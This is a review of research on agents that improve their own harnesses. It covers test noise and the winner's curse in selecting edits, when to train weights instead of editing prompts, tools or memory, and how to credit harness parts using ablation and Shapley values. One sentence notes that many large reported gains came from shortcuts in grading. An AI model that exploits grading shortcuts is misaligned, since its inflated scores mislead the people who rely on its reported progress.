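The table shows how much the requirement depends on the benchmark. SpreadsheetBench consists of spreadsheet edits, and ALFWorld consists of simulated household chores. The last column gives the chance that the best of four methods scores highest when each method is run once and the result is tested once. Guessing would identify the best method 25% of the time.

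| Benchmark | Runs per method to detect 3.4 points, one test per version | The same, with many tests per version | Runs per method to detect 1.2 points, one test per version | Chance of identifying the best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 33 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 75 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 152 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 181 | 33% |

Retesting helps most on Terminal-Bench, where σ makes up most of the variation. But one improvement run there already uses about 43 million tokens, and testing the final version eight times adds another 424 task runs.

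### What 1,030 improvement runs found

These figures come from an unusually large experiment. Zeng and colleagues studied four text methods, which write prompts, skills (documents of instructions for the agent) or memories, and three methods that edit the harness more broadly. They used six models and four benchmarks, but only some of the models for the expensive combinations. They ran each method 8 times per model and benchmark, or 16 times for the text methods with the cheapest model, and tested each final version 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. The experiment took 1,030 improvement runs and more than 2.1 million task runs.

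Sigma ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3. The researchers then compared 341 pairs, each consisting of two methods or a method and the starting agent, on the same model and benchmark. In 217 of them, the long-run averages differed by less than one standard deviation of the difference between one run of each. Most papers print results from one run per method, so their tables can easily put the methods in the wrong order.

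Ranking the methods in the wrong order does not always matter. On Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three of the text methods averaged 73.5%, 72.7% and 71.9%, so someone who picked the wrong one would lose little. Noise is a more serious problem during the improvement run, where the same noisy scores determine which changes are kept.

To study that problem, Zeng and colleagues first tested whether the proposer writes any skills worth keeping. They had a model write 100 skills based on logs from ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. An agent using a randomly chosen skill solved 49.2% of the test tasks. Choosing the best of the 100 skills for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%. Most of that rise is the winner's curse, because choosing the highest scores would have raised the estimate to 58.4% even if all 100 skills were equally good.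 The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better.

This evidence is fairly thin. The 3.4-point excess depends on a statistical assumption about how much the skills could vary, and under a stricter version it falls to 2.2 points, within the margin of error. The calculation also allows a different best skill for each task, while an improver usually has to adopt one version for all tasks. The best single skill scored 57.5%, or 8.3 points above the average. But with 160 task runs per skill, chance alone could give the top scorer among 100 equally good skills an expected lead of nearly 10 points, depending on how difficulty varies among the tasks.

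In a second pool of 100 skills and 11 tasks, none of the common selection methods tested picked the better of two skills more than half the time. Each method used one run per skill and task, or two for the rules built into GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. The researchers used the remaining runs to estimate which skills were truly better. Choosing by score picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the two built-in rules and 45% to 49% for language models that read the full log of a run.

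With so few runs, this result is almost inevitable. If the better skill solves a task with probability p and the other with probability q, running each once and breaking ties with a coin flip picks the better skill with probability 0.5 + (p − q)/2. Even a 10-point difference gives only 55%. An improver that adds up results over a whole selection set has more information, so the coin-flip figure is better read as a warning about tiny tests than as a measure of selection in general.

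The third experiment avoids this objection because it used real improvement runs. Zeng and colleagues took SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, with eight runs for each of two models, and retested all 119 versions from those runs. They used the same 18 validation tasks but ran each task eight times, where the methods had run it once. By the methods' own scores, the agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end. On retesting, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Each round had kept whichever candidate got lucky, and the next round had to beat that inflated score. The runs all started from the same version but drifted apart until the standard deviation between them was 2 to 5 points, as errors caused by σ within each run turned into τ between runs.

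### Paying for better resolution

The most direct remedy is to repeat the tests. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times, basing each decision on the average of 16 validation runs instead of a single run. The mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best final version from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single runs, a mediocre candidate would sometimes score around 80% by luck, and progress stopped within four rounds because no later candidate could beat that score. This experiment is the best evidence that more accurate selection improves the final agent, although the researchers give no margin of error for the 3-point gain, and validation took 16 times as many task runs.

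Repeating tasks has diminishing returns when the goal is to estimate performance on new tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which success rates vary evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Running each four times cuts the variance by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks instead would halve the variance.

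Repeated runs of one task are also not independent, and treating them as if they were makes results look more precise than they are. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates how many tasks a comparison needs, corrects for this. Such errors may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is double the reported one, a comparison needs four times as many runs.

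Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) because doing so changes the behavior being tested and can convert prediction noise into data noise, which repetition can't reduce. Lowering the temperature also may not make results repeatable. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks differ even at temperature zero.

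Another remedy is to give both versions the same tasks. Let a and b be the scores of the incumbent and the candidate on a task. Each is the sum of a true success rate on that task, x or y, and the luck of the particular run. If both versions attempt the same n tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is:

[Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n

With separate sets of tasks, the covariance term would be zero. With shared tasks it is usually positive, because both versions tend to find the same tasks hard. One version's luck is unrelated to the other's, so the covariance comes entirely from the true success rates, and the expression becomes:

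[Var(y − x) + average luck variance of a + average luck variance of b] / n

After a small edit, y is close to x on most tasks, so the first term is nearly zero. Running each version K times on every task divides the luck terms by K. Pairing and repetition therefore reduce different kinds of noise, and repetition can remove a much larger share of the total noise once the comparison is paired.

For a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang reports that a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. A difference has to be about 1.4 times these thresholds to be detected 80% of the time. The benefit can be greater for closely related versions. When Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model, the data noise was only about a sixth of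 the prediction noise, so averaging 36 attempts per problem would make it possible to detect effects a quarter as large.

When tasks are scored only as pass or fail, only the tasks where two versions differ help show which is better. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) therefore tests prompt edits by discarding every task that both versions pass or both fail. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a candidate passes 8 that the incumbent fails and fails 4 that the incumbent passes. If both solve about half the tasks, comparing the versions task by task cuts the standard error of the 4-point lead from about 7 points to 3.4. However, 12 coin flips produce at least 8 heads 19% of the time, so the lead could still easily be luck.

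Choosing more informative tasks can save more task runs than either technique. Suppose a new tool affects a fifth of all tasks and raises the success rate on those by 10 points. The average gain over all tasks is then 2 points. Testing only on the affected tasks makes the gain five times as large with about the same noise, so the agent needs about 1/25 as many runs to detect it. However, the agent has to predict which tasks the tool will affect, and it still needs some runs on the other tasks to check that the tool does no harm there.

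Picking tasks by their past results is harder. Wang points out that when prediction noise is high, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, and nobody can reliably tell which questions cause the noise. A success on a very hard task is informative, but if the agent almost never succeeds, its many failures don't show whether a change helped.

Finally, an improver can measure behavior as well as success. Zeng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's checking commands produced output that would reveal a failure. The variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times lower than that of pass-or-fail results, so its standard deviation was about 4 to 8 times lower. A useful measure must also respond to changes in the agent. A related measure, how often the agent runs a check right after editing a file, showed changes that did not show up in success rates. One method raised it by 9 points,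 and another, with a different model, lowered it by 18.

An agent that checks its work more often doesn't necessarily solve more tasks, so Zeng and colleagues recommend these measures for diagnosis, not for choosing between versions. The measures are most useful for showing whether a change to the agent affected its behavior. If an instruction to run tests after every edit doesn't change how often the agent runs them, there is little point in paying for hundreds of task runs to look for a higher score.

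### Is selection really the bottleneck?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents stop improving because noisy tests fail to identify good changes, not because proposers fail to write them. Their direct evidence comes only from Terminal-Bench, which had the noisiest tests of the four benchmarks, and both pools of skills came from a single model. The gain from 16-fold validation supports the conclusion, but the average final score was 64.4%, which leaves many tasks unsolved even with better selection.

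In other settings, the tests can detect much smaller improvements. In *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026), the standard deviation between improvement runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.98 points, with three tests per task in each run, and the new method led by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Three runs per method can be enough to detect margins of that size, although they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues also exclude systems that evolve a program using a deterministic score. These systems have made steady progress and have little or no test noise to overcome.

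Changes that raise scores a lot are easy to select even with noisy tests. On ALFWorld, two harness-editing methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models because one edit fixed a flaw in the starting agent, which remembered only its last two steps. According to an audit by Zeng and colleagues, many of the other large gains in the literature came from shortcuts in grading. A noisy test can detect those gains too, because they are also large.

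In an independent experiment, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and revise it twice using results from five games. Over 27 such sequences, the average score on 20 held-out games rose by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). The experiment could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more, so it leaves open whether the revisions helped.

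The models never chose to keep an earlier version. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked whichever of the three versions had scored highest on the five development games, the gain rose to 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7), and the number of sequences that ended worse than they began fell from 12 to 5. The development scores were therefore informative here, unlike the scores in the Terminal-Bench pools. One likely reason is that the versions differed more. Ten tests of one harness had a standard deviation of 4 points, while single revisions moved the score by more than 20 points in either direction. However, Lehmann and Vahdati devised the rule after seeing the held-out results, and its advantage over always using the last version is uncertain.

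The same experiment suggests that the proposed changes can also limit progress. With the model Opus 5, the twice-revised harnesses averaged about 40 points, while Tycho, a harness that people helped develop, scored 100. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tycho's developers also used the full set of public games to choose its strategy. Still, choosing better among three versions seems unlikely to close a 60-point gap.

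Stricter selection can also discard useful alternatives, as *Beneath the Surface* (2026) warns. And sometimes the main problem is the model itself rather than how changes are proposed or selected. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes two relevant studies. In one, a small model wrote harness updates as useful as those of a much stronger model. The other concluded that the failures left after harness editing came from the model's own limits. In that case, better tests would only show sooner that no available harness edit helps.

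## Choosing between training the model and editing its harness

When harness edits stop helping, the main alternative is to train the model's weights. Training takes more time and compute, so it is useful to know in advance which failures it could fix. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of failed runs to judge this. It recommends editing the harness when the agent gets stuck before reaching an answer, and training the weights when the agent delivers a poor answer. The paper's evidence supports the advice on editing better than the advice on training.

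### Labeling the failures

Tian and colleagues worked mainly with DeepPlanning, a set of travel-planning tasks. The agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions, keeps track of its findings over many steps, and submits a plan for a multi-day trip. A program scores the plan against fixed constraints. The main models were two sizes of Qwen3.5, with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (4B and 9B).

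The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent several times on a set of development tasks and measure how much its score varies by chance.
2. Record the delivery rate, which is the share of task runs that end with a readable plan, and the average score of the delivered plans.
3. Set aside every run whose plan scores at least 0.5. Give each remaining run one label, for the first signal in the table that it shows.
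4. If many runs deliver nothing, or if loops are the most common failure, edit the harness. If nearly every run delivers and poor plans are the most common failure, train the weights.
5. After successful harness edits, look at what they changed. If they changed what the model does, try to train the gain into the weights. If they changed what the model sees, leave the gain in the harness.

The table lists the labels in the order of checking, with their shares on the development tasks before and after harness editing.

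| Label | Signal | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | At least half the plan's factual claims match nothing the agent retrieved, or it finished with unresolved items | 9% → 3% | 5% → 18% |
| Harness interference | The harness blocked ten or more tool calls, or had to release the agent from a checkpoint | 3% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| Loops and exhausted steps | The agent made the same call three or more times or used 90% of its steps, or the harness ended the run | 64% → 37% | 39% → 17% |
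| Poor plan | None of the above | 10% → 28% | 27% → 25% |
| No failure | The plan scored at least 0.5 | 14% → 32% | 27% → 41% |

A program assigns the labels, so nobody has to read the runs. But each run gets only one label, so an early signal can hide a later problem. For example, a run that loops and would also have produced a poor plan counts only as a loop. Once a harness edit stops the loop, the run counts as a poor plan, which helps explain why poor plans rose from 10% to 28% of the 4B runs while the agent was improving.

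### How much delivery alone can add

An undelivered plan scores zero. If an agent delivers D plans in N runs, its average score S is therefore:

S = (sum of plan scores) / N = (D / N) × (sum of plan scores / D) = r × q

Here r is the delivery rate and q is the average score of the delivered plans. If a change moves these to r′ and q′, the score changes by:

ΔS = r′q′ − rq = q(r′ − r) + r′(q′ − q)

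For the 4B model, harness editing raised r from 0.59 to 0.88 and q from 0.266 to 0.332. The extra deliveries contributed 0.266 × 0.29 = 0.077, and the higher quality contributed 0.88 × 0.066 = 0.058. Together they account for the rise from 0.156 to 0.292, apart from rounding.

The split between delivery and quality depends partly on which quality level is used to value the extra deliveries. Using the new level instead of the old gives 0.096 for delivery and 0.039 for quality. Average quality can also rise because the agent now delivers on different tasks. Tian and colleagues checked this by comparing the fully edited harness with a bare agent on the 35 development tasks where both delivered. Quality differed by only 0.011, so most of the 4B gain came from finishing more plans.

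A change that raises only the delivery rate cannot lift the score above q, the average quality of delivered plans. The original 4B agent had a q of 0.266 and failed to deliver 41% of its plans, so the largest possible gain from better delivery is 0.266 × 0.41 = 0.109. The original 9B agent already delivered 97% of its plans at an average quality of 0.309, so perfect delivery would add only 0.009, too little for the tests to detect. Better plans raise the score more when the agent delivers more of them. Raising q by 0.1 adds 0.059 at a delivery rate of 59% and 0.088 at 88%.

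However, harness editing can still help when the delivery rate is high. Edits to the 9B model's harness raised plan quality from 0.309 to 0.392, although delivery had almost no room to improve. The share of runs that looped fell by more than half. Most of the looping runs had still delivered a plan, so wasted steps had probably been making those plans worse.

### Two harnesses and two sets of weights

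Tian and colleagues split 120 tasks into 48 development tasks, which guided every decision, and 72 held-out tasks for reporting. In each round, a stronger model, Kimi K3, proposed two harness edits. The researchers normally averaged each score over four runs of the whole task set and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. Given their typical standard deviation of 0.023 per run, that threshold is just over two standard errors of the difference between two scores. The test would detect a true difference of about 0.049 80% of the time.

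They then collected 8 runs per development task from the 4B agent and 12 from the 9B agent, all with the edited harness. They kept up to three of the best runs per task and trained each model on its own successes. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights alone. Finally, they tested each model with the old and new harness and with and without the adapter. These are the held-out scores:

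| Weights | 4B, original harness | 4B, edited harness | 9B, original harness | 9B, edited harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| With adapter | 0.290 | 0.379 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

For the 4B model, editing the harness and training the model each gained about 0.13, and doing both gained 0.215. For the 9B model, each method alone gained 0.12 to 0.13, but the combination gained only 0.126, so whichever method came second added nothing measurable.

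The 4B result is less certain than it looks in the table. The scores for the original weights with the edited harness came from two nights earlier, and the same agent's score could drift by 0.05 between nights. The 4B score among them also averaged only two runs. On the development tasks, where all the measurements came from one night, adding the adapter to the edited 4B harness raised the score by 0.041, only slightly above the noise threshold.

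As a control, the researchers trained a 9B adapter on the same inputs but shuffled the model's outputs among them. It scored 0.152 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.379 for the untrained model and 0.426 for the proper adapter measured the same way. This shows that not all training of this kind helps. But training a model to give answers that belong to other inputs should harm it, so the control is easy to beat. A more informative control would train on the best runs from the *original* harness, because that would show whether harness editing had to come first.

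Testing the 26 candidates for the 4B harness took 26 × 4 × 48 = 4,992 task runs, while collecting its training examples took 384. If examples from the original harness worked as well, someone could get much of the gain without the long harness search, although training would also use computing time.

The labels also did not cleanly separate the two methods. Training the 4B model mainly repaired process failures, raising held-out delivery from 55% to 78% and cutting loops from 65% to 45%. Training the 9B model reduced poor plans from 28% to 5%. Tian and colleagues think each adapter learned what its examples demonstrated, which was finishing for the 4B model and planning well for the 9B model.

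A bigger problem for the rule is that training did little for the agent whose failure labels pointed to it. After harness editing, the 9B agent delivered 99% of its plans, and its most common failure was poor plans. Training then cut poor plans from 19% to 6% of held-out runs, but other failures replaced them and the score rose by 0.007. Adding training helped the 4B agent more, although its most common failure was still loops. For both sizes, training all the weights on about 200 runs scored roughly 0.04 higher than training the adapter, but the researchers tried this only with the original harness.

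### Where the gains stopped

Harness editing produced no measurable gain on three other models, MiniCPM5-2B, Spark-X2.5-4B and Ministral-3-8B. Their delivered plans scored only 0.13 to 0.17 before editing. Five rounds of edits raised MiniCPM5-2B's delivery rate from 61% to 71%, but the average quality of its plans fell from 0.173 to 0.156, so its overall score barely changed. Spark-X2.5-4B made fewer unsupported claims after editing, but the runs that would have ended in such claims mostly produced poor plans instead. Nobody trained these three models, so the results don't show that training would have worked better.

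Tian and colleagues conclude that harness editing is unlikely to help when delivered plans score below about 0.18. They chose this threshold after seeing the results, and no model they compared had a starting score between 0.17 and 0.27. The threshold is also specific to DeepPlanning's scoring.

A fourth model, Gemma 4 12B, was a better test of the advice to train. It delivered 98% of its plans from the start, and poor plans were its largest class at 40%. As the rule predicts, harness edits gained only 0.012 on held-out tasks. But training an adapter gained only 0.018, and training all the weights lowered the score by 0.003. The training examples came from a harness that had hardly improved, which may be why training helped so little.

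The second benchmark was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. Thirteen rounds of harness editing raised the 9B agent's score on 117 unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. The agent delivered an answer 77% of the time, up from 49%, and the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same. Most of the gain on the development tasks came from one edit, which kept the two most recent web pages in the model's input instead of only the latest.

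Training did not transfer that gain to the model's weights. With the original harness, the trained models scored 0.216 and 0.231, compared with 0.256 for the untrained model. With the edited harness, they scored 0.327 and 0.331, compared with 0.344. With each harness, the differences between the trained and untrained models were within the benchmark's noise threshold of 0.064. Tian and colleagues explain that a model can learn habits from its earlier runs but not how to read a page that the harness no longer shows it.

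This explanation makes sense, but it rests on one benchmark where training worked and one where it didn't. Training also failed to help when the second page was still there, so these examples may have been less useful. A direct test would be to make both kinds of edit on the same benchmark and try to train each gain into the model separately.

### Systems that change both parts

Other systems switch between editing and training without using the labels. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to a language model. After each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record and either rewrites the harness or chooses a training method and trains the task model, gpt-oss-120b. It has no numerical threshold for switching, but on all three reported tasks it edited the harness first and moved to training when scores stopped rising.

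| Task (higher scores are better) | Start | Best with harness edits | Best after training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics processor | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Restoring missing data on gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues did not test training alone, so the harness edits may have been unnecessary on some tasks. Because training in the legal task used scores from programs run on the test cases, 70.1% is not a held-out result. The improvement on gene data came from two lines of code that round the output to non-negative whole numbers. A harness edit could have added those lines, so the harness search missed an improvement that did not require changing the weights.

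Stalled progress also doesn't clearly show that it's time to train the model. In an early experiment by Tian and colleagues with a 9B model, one lucky score set the standard so high that the next eight candidates failed to meet it. A system that switches to training when progress stops could treat a stall like this as the limit of harness editing and start training too early.

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed order, editing the harness before training the model. In each round, a customer-service agent built on Gemma 4 12B handles a new batch of simulated conversations. The same base model then diagnoses the failures and writes new rules for the agent, and training follows. The system adopts each change only if it passes a validation test.

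The rules come first because of how the training method works. It runs a group of G attempts at a task and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. For a task with success rate p, the chance of such a useless group is:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each group has 16 attempts and the success rate is 2%, every attempt fails in 72% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If a new harness rule raises the success rate to 20%, that share falls to 3%. Editing the harness can therefore make training more productive even when it doesn't raise the average score by much.

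After two rounds, the agent's success rate rose by 12.5 percentage points on retail tasks and 19.5 on airline tasks, none of which the system had used for training or selection. Part of the airline gain made up for an earlier loss, because Zhang and colleagues had divided the airline's policy into separate documents, which lowered the starting success rate by 11.5 points. Compared with the benchmark's standard agent, which sees the whole policy at once, the gains were 11.8 points on retail tasks and 8.0 on airline tasks.

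They also tested the rules and the trained weights separately. On airline tasks that the starting agent never solved, the agent succeeded 27% of the time with only the rules and 5% with only the trained weights. On tasks that the starting agent always solved, across both subjects, it succeeded 87% to 93% of the time with the rules and 95% to 99% with the trained weights. The rules supplied missing knowledge, and training made the agent more consistent at what it could already do. Without the rules, the trained model was hardly better than before training at calculating airline fees and prices.

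This result complicates the advice to train when the answer is poor. A wrong fee is a content failure, but if the agent lacks the relevant rule, writing the rule down works better than training. The 12B model that diagnosed the failures attributed 56% of them to missing, unclear or unread guidance, and the other 44% to the agent not following clear guidance it had read. These percentages are rough, given the model's size. Still, checking whether the agent had the information it needed could divide "poor plan" failures into cases for editing and cases for training.

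In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues let the model being trained make the choice as it works. At each step, their 8-billion-parameter model can submit a solution or edit its own harness. The model gets no reward for the edit itself, so changing its prompts or memory helps only if it leads to a better solution. Each edit affects only the current run until a review at the end of the phase. On a geometry problem about spacing 11 points in a triangle, the system reached 0.0361 with training and 0.0219 with fixed weights. Training helped on that problem, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model chose good moments to edit.

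Switching between training and harness editing more often may be better than waiting for progress to stall. *WHALE* (2026) alternates short periods of training with searches for a better harness. On the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, harness search alone matched the best accuracy from training and used far fewer runs. On mathematics, harness search helped only after training had changed the model's weights. Alternating small updates also gave higher accuracy with fewer resources than finishing training before editing the harness. *HarnessX* (2026) instead updates both the model and the harness in every round, using the same stored runs.

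When both the model and the harness change, a harness that suits one set of weights may not suit the next. *Co-Harness* (2026), which alternates between training and harness editing, notes that training can change which harness edits are meaningful. *VACE* (2026) therefore tests each harness edit with the latest trained version of the model. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) keeps earlier harness designs and model versions so it can return to them.

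The choice of training examples also affects how well a model works with its harness. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) finds that training a weaker model to copy a stronger model's complete runs can make it work less well with a harness designed around the weaker model. Correcting the weaker model at points it reaches in its own runs avoids this. A model can also become too dependent on one harness. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a team building shopping hosts for live video found that training with a single harness lowered the model's score on a general instruction-following test by 7.7 points. They avoided the loss by varying the harness's names, wording and tools during training and adding a stage that restored general skills. Anyone who expects to keep editing the harness after training should consider doing the same.

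Direct comparisons of all the options are still weak. *JoMoHa* (2026) reports 97.0% for joint optimization, 89.5% for training alone and 80.5% for harness editing alone, but its training-only agent did not use the harness. In *Beyond Weight Updates*, Chen (2026) trains the weights and edits the harness separately, then combines them, and does not decide when to switch between them. Chen reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 31% at the start, 48% with harness edits, 52% with training and 61% with both. Each configuration had only one training run, so these figures can't establish the size of the advantage.

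### When the labels mislead

The harness helps define the failures used to guide its own improvement. Doubling the step limit, for instance, would remove the "exhausted" label from some runs even if the agent behaved no better. Tian and colleagues accepted an edit that accidentally removed a rule stopping the agent after twenty identical calls. Such edits can change the labels even when the quality of the work stays the same, so it is safer to set the limits used for diagnosis before the search begins and keep them constant.

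The information the proposer receives also affects which failures look impossible to fix. In the 4B and 9B experiments, Kimi K3 received detailed figures on the harness's own checks, but no summary of why plans lost points. Poor plans may have persisted because the proposer lacked information about what was wrong with them. The researchers added this summary in the Gemma experiment, but the harness gain was still within noise, and one attempt with one model is too little to show whether the missing summary mattered.

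Some edits fail because the model never uses them. The judge rejected all the tools that Kimi K3 wrote for the 9B agent because the agent never called them. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar finding, in which Qwen3-32B opened an available skill document in only a quarter of its runs. When this happens, harness editing seems to have reached its limit, and the useful next step may be to train the model to use the tools it already has.

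It is also unclear how far the rule extends to the strongest models. Tian and colleagues tried one of their edited harnesses with Kimi K3 as the agent, and its held-out score rose from 0.402 to 0.451. On the development tasks, the model had already delivered 97% of its plans before the change, and most of the gain came from better plans. It also used less than half as many steps with the edited harness. The comparison has no noise estimate of its own, but it is another case in which editing the harness improved the content of plans when nearly all of them were already being delivered.

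## Choosing which part of the harness to edit

An improver that has decided to edit the harness must still choose between prompts, memory, tools and control code. It could favor the parts that have produced gains so far, but each part's contribution is hard to measure because the parts depend on one another, and two reasonable methods can produce opposite results for the same part.

### Removing one part

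The most common method is to remove one part of the finished harness and see how far the score falls. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARNESS²* with a system that rewrites the harness for each new task. On coding, web and office tasks, their agent, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 72.4 with its original harness and 80.8 with the rewritten ones. In separate tests, the researchers then removed the prompts, the skills (instruction documents) or the scripts from the rewritten harnesses.

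| Change in points | Average | Code | Web | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without prompts (average falls to 79.3) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss without skills (falls to 75.5) | 5.3 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Loss without scripts (falls to 77.1) | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Sum of the three losses | 10.5 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Total gain from rewriting | 8.4 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The three losses add up to 10.5 points, although the rewriting gained only 8.4. This can happen when parts depend on each other. Suppose a skill tells the agent to run a script that checks a spreadsheet. The skill is useless if the script is missing, and the agent never runs the script unless the skill tells it to. Removing either one loses the full benefit of the pair, so adding the two losses counts that benefit twice.

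For two parts, let a and b be the gain from each one alone, and c the extra gain from having both:

total gain = a + b + c

sum of single additions = a + b

sum of single removals = (a + c) + (b + c) = a + b + 2c

When the parts need each other, c is positive, and the losses from removing each part separately add up to more than the total. If the parts do the same job, c is negative and the losses add up to less. For example, if two checks catch the same mistake, removing either one does no harm, but removing both would.

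The 2.1-point excess in the table could also be chance. If each average comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the main results, the excess has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 1.5-point loss without prompts is also within noise, but the losses without skills and scripts are large enough to take seriously.

### Adding one part

The opposite method puts one finished part into the original harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that had only a shell tool and ran ten rounds of harness editing on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analyzed the failures and proposed the edits. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

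Those 89 tasks also guided the edits, so 77.0% is not a held-out result. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used for the edits, the new harness scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original, and used 12% fewer tokens.

Lin and colleagues then tested four parts separately:

| Part added to the original harness | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: 12 lessons about easily missed cases | 75.3% | +5.6 |
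| Tools: a shell that also shows relevant hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Control code: a compulsory check before finishing | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| Prompt: 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The four changes add up to 8.8 points, more than the 7.3 from the full harness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to duplication. The memory, the control code and the prompt all push the agent to recheck its work, so an agent with all three wastes steps on repeated checks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the full harness.

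The explanation is plausible, but the scores are too noisy to establish it. All four single-part scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 89, which suggests that the agent attempted each task only once. The prompt appears to lower the score by two tasks. If the noise is similar to what Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench, each change in score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Memory's gain is then twice its standard error, while the other three changes are indistinguishable from zero.

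### Averaging over orders of adding

A third method adds the parts in every possible order and averages the gain each one brings when its turn comes. The result is the part's *Shapley value*, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. With n parts, the value of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score of a harness with only those parts. For two parts, the formula gives a + c/2 and b + c/2, so each part gets half of their joint benefit.

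The travel-planning agent that Tian and colleagues built on a 9B model shows how much the method matters. Its harness included a ledger, where the agent records what it has found, and a lessons file written during improvement. The held-out scores were 0.346 with neither, 0.362 with the ledger alone, 0.292 with the lessons alone and 0.438 with both. The three methods divide the credit as follows:

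| Method | Ledger | Lessons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the bare agent | 0.016 | −0.054 | −0.038 |
| Remove from the full harness | 0.146 | 0.076 | 0.222 |
| Shapley value | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0.092 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the actual gain of 0.092, which they do by construction. But the lessons' low value of 0.011 is a poor reason to delete them, because deleting them reduces the gain by 0.076. Their value is low because half the orders add the lessons before the ledger. In the version without a ledger, 61 of 95 final plans cited ledger entries that did not exist. Removal is the relevant test for deciding what to delete, and addition is the relevant test for deciding what to give a bare agent first. Shapley values are better suited to reporting how much of a total gain each part accounts for.

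These figures are approximate. The scores come from two machines whose results could differ by up to 0.03. The ledger's share also includes an exit gate and a checkpoint that depend on it. The bare agent also lacked four rules that block certain actions, although removing those rules from the full harness made no measurable difference.

The methods also differ greatly in price. The table assumes 100 tasks with four runs of each, or 400 task runs per version.

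| Method | Versions to test with n parts | Task runs, 4 parts | Task runs, 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals or additions, plus the bare and full versions | n + 2 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 6,400 | 102,400 |

Calculating exact values for eight parts would cost about $205,000 at the $2 per task run that Robeyns and colleagues paid. Averaging over ten random orders would need at most 72 versions, or 28,800 task runs, but would add sampling error. Grouping the parts is often more practical, since three groups, as in the *HARNESS²* experiment, have only eight combinations.

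### What the agent would have built instead

These methods measure what a part contributes to one finished harness. Because none of them repeats the improvement process, they don't measure how the harness would have turned out if the editor had been unable to change that part from the start. Xu and colleagues make this distinction about their own removals. If their editor had been unable to change prompts, it might have put the same advice into a skill, and the harness might have performed just as well.

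The editing logs from Tian and colleagues contain such substitutions. For the 4B agent, the proposer suggested a lesson about failed coordinate lookups, which the judge rejected, and then in the next round a tool for the same problem, which the judge accepted. For the 9B agent, it proposed a hotel-location check as both a lesson and a tool in a single round, and only the lesson was kept.

To find out what the agent would have built without changing a given part, researchers have to lock that part and rerun the improvement process several times, because runs differ so much. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds took about 32 hours. Three such runs for each of four locked parts would take about 16 days if run one after another.

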